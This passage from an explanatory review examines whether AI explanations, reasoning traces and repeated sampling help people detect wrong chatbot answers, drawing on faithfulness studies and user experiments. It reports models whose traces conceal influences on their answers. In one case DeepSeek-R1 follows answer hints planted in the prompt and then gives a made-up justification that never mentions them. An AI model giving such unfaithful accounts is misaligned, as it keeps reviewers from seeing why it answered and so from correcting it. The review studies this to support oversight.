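If half of the answers follow the preference and the trace records this in 40% of them, the other 60% go unrecorded, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. For every model, traces recorded the tailoring less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between messages and tools.

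The study used opinions, not contracts, so its rates may not apply to a café lease. But it suggests a risk in connecting a chatbot to one's email before asking it a question. If the owner has written to friends about wanting to leave early, the answer may favor leaving early without the trace showing that influence.

### Useful reasons that are unfaithful, and faithful reasons that are wrong

In one case from the Redwood post, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. She is alert, knows that refusing will kill her, and shows no signs of depression. The prompt also contained computer code suggesting that the expected answer was to seek a court-appointed guardian. In its trace, the model repeatedly concluded that the doctors should offer insulin and let her refuse it, but it also returned several times to the code. In its visible response, the model chose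 the guardian, citing her isolation and possible "subtle cognitive issues", and did not mention the code.

That justification is unfaithful, but a reviewer can still check it against the question and see that nothing in the case supports the supposed cognitive problems. This is why Fok and Weld thought faithfulness matters little for a single decision. It matters more when a reviewer wants to predict the next error. From this justification, a reviewer might conclude that the model is overcautious about elderly patients, when the actual problem is that it follows answers it finds in the prompt.

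An unfaithful trace can also reveal how the model got its answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a made-up example in which the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In the trace, the model says the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is false, but a reader can still follow the arithmetic. METR gave models maths problems that they could not solve without a clue, and had another model read the traces without seeing the clues. The second model detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine solutions. A busy person would probably do worse, and would first need access to the full trace.

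Faithful reasons can also lead to wrong answers. If the chatbot wrongly says that the café owner can leave early because the contract allows ninety days' notice, and that phrase did produce the answer, the explanation is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested faithfulness separately from accuracy. They inserted a flawed argument into a model's reasoning, then checked whether the reasoning or the answer changed and whether the two agreed. A model that adopts the flawed argument and follows it consistently to a wrong answer counts as faithful. Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because parts of the output were inconsistent with each other. After accounting for the model and the type of task, the researchers found no significant link between faithfulness and accuracy.

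A mistake in the reasoning doesn't prove that the answer is wrong either. *GRACE* (2026) uses "unfaithful" in another sense, for a step that departs from the source text. Of the reasoning traces with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, sometimes because the model corrected itself or used outside knowledge that happened to be true. A reviewer who rejected every answer with a bad step would reject about as many right answers as wrong ones. A bad step could still be a useful warning if answers without one are right much more often.

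### Repeated runs, lists and stated probabilities

A reviewer who wants alternatives can repeat the prompt, ask for a list, or ask for a list with a probability for each item. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recommended the third method in *Verbalized Sampling*, which is named after it.

They were trying to solve a problem called mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few responses. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their responses, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that raters favour typical text even between responses they consider equally correct. In their mathematical model, training on such ratings makes the common responses more common. Among equally good responses:

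new share ∝ (original share)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model originally gives two equally good readings of a clause 60% and 40% of the time. If γ is 3, training changes these shares to about 77% and 23%. Five runs would then all give the more common reading about 27% of the time, compared with 8% before.

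Asking for a list avoids some of this repetition, because one response has to contain several items. Verbalized sampling also asks for probabilities, with a prompt such as "generate 5 responses with their probabilities". In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time. Direct requests for the name of a US state kept producing California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each state's name appears in a large body of training text.

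This result also suggests that a reviewer should be careful with the probabilities, because they may reflect how common an answer is rather than how likely it is to be right. If most discussions of notice clauses ignore minimum terms, the wrong reading of the café lease could get the highest probability.

Reviewers may not need to ask for probabilities to get variety, and for most of them a plain list seems enough. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, one version of the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and adding probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. With the smaller Llama 8B, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

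The share of repeated runs that give an answer isn't a reliable probability either, so four matching answers out of five don't mean an 80% chance of being right. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that these models can describe a distribution but fail to sample from it. One of its prompts told a model that it had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target, and asked it to correct this.

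### Disagreement as a warning

Repeated runs can still help find errors, because a model that lacks the information to answer a question may give different answers each time. Self-consistency uses the runs only for a majority vote, but a reviewer can also use them to decide which answers to check.

Counting votes is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for free text, where two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to handle this problem, and Farquhar and colleagues developed the method in a 2024 journal article, according to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024).

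Suppose the café owner's prompt goes to the chatbot ten times. Six replies say that ninety days' notice is enough, three say that the lease can't end before month 36, and one says that the answer depends on the missing schedule. A second program compares the replies in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. "You can leave after ninety days" and "ninety days' notice will do" go in the same group. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for the next step, in which p is the share of replies in each group:

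semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

For groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, the result is about 0.90. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give the maximum of log 10, about 2.30. Dividing 0.90 by that maximum gives the lease a score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instead of counting answers equally, some versions weight each one by the probability the model assigned to it, as *OpenHalDet* (2026) does.

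A majority vote on these ten replies would select the wrong answer and hide the disagreement. The owner would see from the semantic entropy that this question needs checking, but not which answer is right.

Neither method can detect a mistake that appears in all ten replies. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often replies agree, using ten replies to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten replies had the same meaning. On those questions, methods based on repeated runs scored 0.5, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's uncertainty about each successive token did slightly better, at 0.603, but most chat products don't show it.

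The later stages of training seem to cause much of this uniformity. Qwen3-14B gave ten replies with the same meaning on 28.5% of questions, while the version without that training did so on only 1.0%. The rate was 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. A reviewer who doesn't know how often a model's replies all agree can still treat disagreement as a warning, but shouldn't be reassured when they match.

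### Several answers with one error

The value of agreement depends on whether the answers' errors are independent. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and the errors in five answers are independent, all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the five answers are always either all right or all wrong, that probability is 20%.

Real answers are probably somewhere between independent and identical. The middle column below shows the case where the answers are independent on half the questions and identical on the other half, with a 20% error rate on both halves.

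| | Independent | Half and half | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers wrong | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of error when all five agree | about 0.1% | 15% | 20% |

Even when the answers are independent on half of the questions, unanimous agreement lowers the chance of error only from 20% to 15%, because most of the unanimous answers come from the other half, where the answers always agree.

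Some recent studies have measured how similar models' outputs are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, and found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models often wrote very similar responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the study had compared these responses with responses to unrelated requests, which will be less alike than any two answers to the same request. They still found some extra similarity in their reanalysis, but left open whether the claimed effect is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

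*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has a better comparison because people responded to the same requests as the models. Researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar each pair was, with 1 as the closest match. Across 23 models and 13 languages, the average similarity was 0.857 for two responses from the same model, 0.750 for responses from two different models, and 0.657 for responses from two people. Using two models therefore gave more variety than running one model twice, but less than asking two people.

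*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. This tests for shared mistakes more directly than comparing models' stories or metaphors does. If the models chose at random among the wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Actual agreement was substantially higher, and reached 97% for one pair of closely related Llama models. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, so a second opinion from another leading model may be less independent than it looks.

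*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a reviewer would have needed some way other than counting votes to recognise the correct answer.

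## Experiments with a single explanation

Tests on the models show what an explanation may leave out, but not how people respond to it. To study people's responses, researchers show them a model's answers with and without an explanation and compare which answers they accept. In most of these experiments, people who saw explanations accepted more of the right answers but didn't catch more of the wrong ones, though an experiment with logic questions had a very different result.

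### Factual questions with explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half of the time. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

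To get the explanations, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong, and asked why that answer was correct. The explanations were therefore after-the-fact, unlike the reasoning traces and summaries tested in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answers. The last two columns apply the formulas for sensitivity and acceptance bias to those rates.

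| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ | Acceptance bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources were more useful because they led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

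The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wrote 32 questions based on two children's books of strange facts, tested them on 50 people without help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. On questions like these, the wrong answer is often the one people already believe. Some participants probably accepted Theta's wrong answers because they would have given the same answers anyway, and the two-step definition of overreliance would not count those cases. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates.

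People rated the explanations for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale for how well a response justified its answer. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, from 65.3% when Theta gave a wrong answer by itself to 27.6% when it added an explanation. This could matter a good deal outside the experiment, where a follow-up question might expose the mistake.

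Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In the Brazil example, the answer was yes, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so some of this difference may be due to the questions themselves.

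The links were real and relevant and led to mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When a response gave a wrong answer with sources, participants reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people clicked more often. In an earlier study, 16 people who described their thoughts to the researchers while using ChatGPT opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment.

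Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7 points. If those increases held elsewhere, reviewers would make more correct decisions with both than with sources alone whenever fewer than about 43% of the answers were wrong, but they would also accept more of the wrong answers.

### Evidence beside the answer

Few people follow links, so in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same page as the answer. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, along with its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

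One group saw nothing else. A second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation referred to specific passages in the documents.

| Group | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
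| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in acceptance were not statistically significant, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups, much higher than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the two tasks differed in more than access to evidence. Kim and colleagues made people commit to one answer or the other, whereas Warren and colleagues let them choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so someone with doubts could reject a verdict without knowing the right answer.

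Participants who had explanations opened fewer documents but did about as well, which suggests that the explanations saved some effort. This is a benefit under the cost-benefit account, although it depends on the explanations quoting the documents fairly. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence taken out of context could be highly persuasive, and that people may find it harder to notice when this has happened in longer or more complex documents.

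### Predictions about incomes, grades and car prices

In the next two experiments, people had no documents that could settle the question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions with help from GPT-4o. Half judged whether a person in a US census dataset earned more than a certain amount. The other half judged whether a secondary school student passed a course, based on facts such as study time, absences and the parents' education. GPT-4o's own predictions were correct about three quarters of the time for incomes and two thirds of the time for students.

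Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed GPT-4o more often when they saw explanations, though the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. Reliance seemed to level off with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because their exaggerated and manipulative language put people off. Participants also took longest to decide after reading these explanations, even though the timer started only once the full text had appeared.

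Explanations did not improve accuracy. Most predictions were right, so accuracy should have improved slightly if explanations had raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions equally. Marusich and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions by at least as much as agreement with right ones, and sometimes by more. This suggests that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

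With predictions alone, 30.0% of people did better than GPT-4o, compared with 31.2% with neutral explanations and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles. These differences could be due to chance.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a small improvement in accuracy with a newer model, GPT-5.1. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable. The model's advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not statistically significant. By the usual formulas, d′ rose only from 0.27 to 0.35, and c fell from −0.39 to −0.49.

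Accuracy therefore rose because people accepted more right advice, not because they caught more errors. Even the best group, which saw explanations and extra detail about the advice, made the right decision 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% it would have reached by accepting every recommendation. Across all groups, people rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice, partly because there was three times as much right advice.

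### Logic questions and visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with explanations. They gave 80 university students in science and technology subjects ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Each group of 20 students saw its answers either alone or with one of three kinds of support. All students earned money for each correct answer.

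| Support | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. The last column counts cases where a student rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one. This is harder than just catching an error, because each question had four options.

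About two thirds of the 24-point gain in accuracy came from students accepting more right answers, and the rest from their correcting more wrong ones. Each group of 20 students had 80 chances to correct an error. The group that saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38, while the group that saw only its answers corrected 22.

The difference in accuracy is clearly significant, but the evidence on corrections is less certain. The paper gives the same test statistics for corrections as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, and it doesn't report a direct test between these two groups for corrections. All 38 corrections also involved the same four questions, so different errors might give a different result.

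Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight panels of shapes that followed a pattern, and students chose the missing ninth panel from eight options. The 100 students were again in groups of 20. Those without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, probabilities or a heatmap to the AI's answer did not significantly change accuracy.

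Students who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. The group that saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the differences in correction rates fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison is also imperfect because the probabilities came from a different AI, and the researchers chose puzzles separately for each condition to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

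A smaller study separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Twenty-seven students first tried each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a text or heatmap explanation. They could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation, so the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

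### Whether verifiability accounts for the difference

Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only when people can use them to check the answer fits most of these results. An explanation of a student's record can't confirm that the student passed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people couldn't tell whether the facts in an explanation were true, but sources gave them a way to find out. People could check the contradictory explanations with arithmetic or careful reading, without any outside knowledge.

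Everything needed to check an answer to the visual puzzles is on the screen, but a reader still has to match each sentence of the explanation to shapes and positions in the panels. The written directions in the maze experiments had the same drawback. Cohen and colleagues suggest that having to turn words into spatial patterns may have made the explanations hard to use.

The type of question can't by itself account for Cohen and colleagues' result. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to check the answer, and the explanation is in the same form as the question. But Bansal and colleagues used LSAT questions too, and found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues took their expert-written explanations from that earlier study, and students who saw them scored only 7 points higher than those who saw answers alone, compared with 24 points higher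 for those who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations.

A more likely reason is that ChatGPT-5's explanations covered more options. The researchers' prompt asked for one or two sentences on each of the four options, including those the model had not chosen. If students saw all of these, they could compare the options much as Fok and Weld predicted people would compare routes to several maze exits. The best result in this group of experiments may therefore support something closer to Miller's proposal to show evidence about every option, rather than a single explanation, although the students also saw a recommendation.

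ChatGPT-5 may also have written clearer explanations than the short expert ones. The expert-written set included the earlier study's invented arguments for wrong answers, which may have been unusually convincing. And with only 20 students in each group, the true benefit could be much smaller than 24 points. A better test, which Cohen and colleagues did not run, would show one group ChatGPT-5's comments on its chosen option and another group its comments on all four.

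For the café owner, this would mean asking the chatbot what in the lease supports each possible answer, not only why it said yes. However, the chatbot's list of possible answers, unlike the four LSAT options, might leave out the right one.

### Length

A longer explanation gives a reviewer more to check, but it can also look more authoritative. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) studied this with 301 people and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

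The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

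A second experiment compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short explanations (a median of 24 to 34 words), and statements with no reasoning, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they were no better at spotting errors, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning.

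Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found signs that a medium length might be best. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to questions from a critical thinking test. Seven of the responses contained planted errors, and the table shows the researchers' estimates of how often people caught them.

| Length of response | Errors caught | 95% range |
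|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

This is weak evidence for an ideal length. There were only seven wrong responses, or two or three at each of the three lengths, so one unusually obvious error could produce much of the difference. The researchers also sorted the responses by length afterwards instead of writing the same response at three lengths.

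They planted the errors by changing only the conclusion and leaving the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could notice that the two didn't match. Some participants did, and one described "a switch at the end". But people missed nearly half of the errors in the medium-length responses and more than two thirds in the others. Together with the Brazil example, this suggests that a contradiction in an explanation is a useful warning that many people will overlook.

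### Irrelevant explanations and expressions of doubt

If people gain confidence just from seeing an explanation, even an irrelevant one should have some effect. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but they used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers, so their results only hint at what people might do.

The models estimated how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use would be. They saw either no explanation, an explanation of that forecast, or an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% respectively, with no significant difference. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the irrelevant one. The increases were small, and the one for the irrelevant explanation narrowly missed significance,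 but confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

In another test, the researchers fed false consumption figures into the forecasting program and asked the models to identify unreliable forecasts. The models flagged 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation but only 15% with one. With an explanation, they also accepted slightly more of the reliable forecasts, 98.3% instead of 95.0%. By the usual formula, d′ hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.08. The explanations made the models more willing to accept any forecast, as in the invented example with 100 answers.

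The wording of an explanation can also make readers more cautious. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people thought an answer less likely to be correct when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, so that less probable answers had less certain wording, people separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations.

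This study reanalyzed existing responses rather than testing a working system, and it relied on internal probabilities that most chatbot users can't see. Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not have the same effect. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers.

Better-matched wording also did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like Blake in Fok and Weld's example, they could learn to doubt an answer without knowing a better one.

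## Experiments with arguments for and against an answer

Nearly all the explanations described so far give reasons only for the model's answer. When researchers have added arguments against it, people have tended to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. It is less clear whether people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Fact-checking with both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers decide whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. The people who wrote the claims had tried to make them hard to judge. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

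The experiment had five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, as a search engine might show them. The third saw a verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), which had the same passages in its prompt. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two arguments from ChatGPT side by side, one for the claim and one against it, but no verdict.

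People took about 1.0 minutes per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages, and their accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%. People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people with explanations would have done slightly better by copying every verdict.

The values in the table come from converting the published accuracy figures into rates of agreement with ChatGPT's verdict and then applying the usual formulas. People who saw no verdict could still agree with it by reaching the same conclusion.

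| What people saw | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Sensitivity, d′ | Acceptance bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, arguments for both sides cut agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from 65% to 44% and with its right verdicts from 87% to 73%. Both changes were statistically significant, but d′, which measures how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, barely changed. People became much less ready to agree with ChatGPT but hardly any better at recognising its mistakes. Some of the drop in agreement was inevitable, because the people who saw both sides had no verdict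 to follow.

If a model is right 78% of the time, switching from one-sided to two-sided explanations would lead people to reject about 11 more right answers in every 100 decisions and accept about 5 fewer wrong ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. Two-sided explanations would lead to more correct decisions overall only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time.

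People also wrote down how they had decided. In 41.8% of the reasons they gave for decisions with two-sided explanations, they compared the strength of the arguments. In another 26.9%, they relied on the fact that both arguments supported the same answer. This happened because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue the side it was given. When asked to explain why a claim was false, it might reply that the claim was true. This was a useful clue, but a newer model that follows such instructions more reliably might not provide it.

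On other claims, ChatGPT argued the wrong side by inventing a fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument against it gave the correct rank, fifth, while the argument for it repeated that Torre was third. A reader with no other source had to choose between two confident statements. The group with Wikipedia passages could look the fact up. It did about as well as the two-sided group on the claims ChatGPT got wrong (54% and 56% correct) and somewhat better on the rest, although the difference on the rest could be due to chance.

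### Hard science questions

The two-sided group in that experiment never saw an answer to accept or reject, so their task was closer to using Miller's evaluative AI than to checking a chatbot's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed every participant an answer and asked whether it was correct.

The researchers took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers gave everyone the same four problems and drew the other four at random.

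The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two saw explanations written afterwards by DeepSeek V3, a different model from the one that had answered. One of these groups saw one-sided explanations, giving reasons the answer was correct, and the other saw two-sided explanations, with up to 250 words for each side.

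| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ | Acceptance bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

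Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because people shown these explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people shown no explanation. But people shown summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and people shown traces accepted far more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, which is also an improvement.

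People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well, as measured by d′, and both groups were about 60% accurate. But traces made people more willing to accept answers in general, whereas people who saw two-sided explanations were about as willing as those who saw no explanation. This difference in acceptance bias doesn't affect accuracy when half of the answers are wrong. With a model that is usually right, people would make more correct decisions with traces but accept fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations.

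The paper also uses a measure called false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

For the trace group this is 54 ÷ (54 + 75), or 41.9%. The figure was 40.9% with two-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 43.9% with one-sided explanations and 47.3% with no explanation. This conflicts with the paper's statement that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation. The researchers suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it, but they had assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have known equally little.

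### Why traces may have helped

People said in only 56.5% of cases that the trace had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 83.0% for one-sided ones. The one-sided explanations rated best even though they came from another model that had played no part in producing the answer, so they could not have described how R1 reached it.

People seem to have taken an unhelpful trace as a warning that the answer might be wrong. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The published percentages imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. An unhelpful trace is therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer, but a polished explanation written after the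 fact may hide that sign.

The arguments against an answer also had a weakness. The prompt gave DeepSeek V3 the problem and R1's answer but none of R1's working. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity. Objections like these could apply to almost any answer, so they would make a reader more cautious about right answers as well as wrong ones.

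The effect of two-sided explanations may also depend on how much people already knew. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given time, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations, 51.8% with summaries and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was lowest with two-sided explanations (61.5%) and highest with the answer alone (80.0%). The researchers had chosen people who would seldom know the answer, so the last two figures probably come from few judgments.

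The layout of reasoning can affect whether people find a mistake in it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants, using GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, some with a single planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also marked correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they tended to trust these formats without wanting to check them. The task was to find a bad step, which is easier to define than deciding whether a final answer is right.

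### Which differences could be chance

Each group in the exam-question study made 192 to 200 judgments, about half of them on wrong answers, so the margin of error is wide. The 95% range for the share of wrong answers the two-sided group accepted is 37.2% to 56.8%. The rates for three of the other four groups fall inside that range, and the 58.0% for one-sided explanations is just above it.

Each group's d′ is uncertain by about ±0.36, even if every judgment is treated as independent. Two groups would have to differ by roughly 0.5 for the difference to be statistically significant. The largest difference, between the trace and no explanation, is 0.42, so the data do not establish that any of the explanations improved sensitivity or that one kind improved it more than another.

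In an appendix, Palod and colleagues report regressions that allow for differences between people and between questions. They compare the two-sided group with each of the others:

| Comparison with two-sided explanations | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p = 0.156 | p = 0.112 | p = 0.032 |
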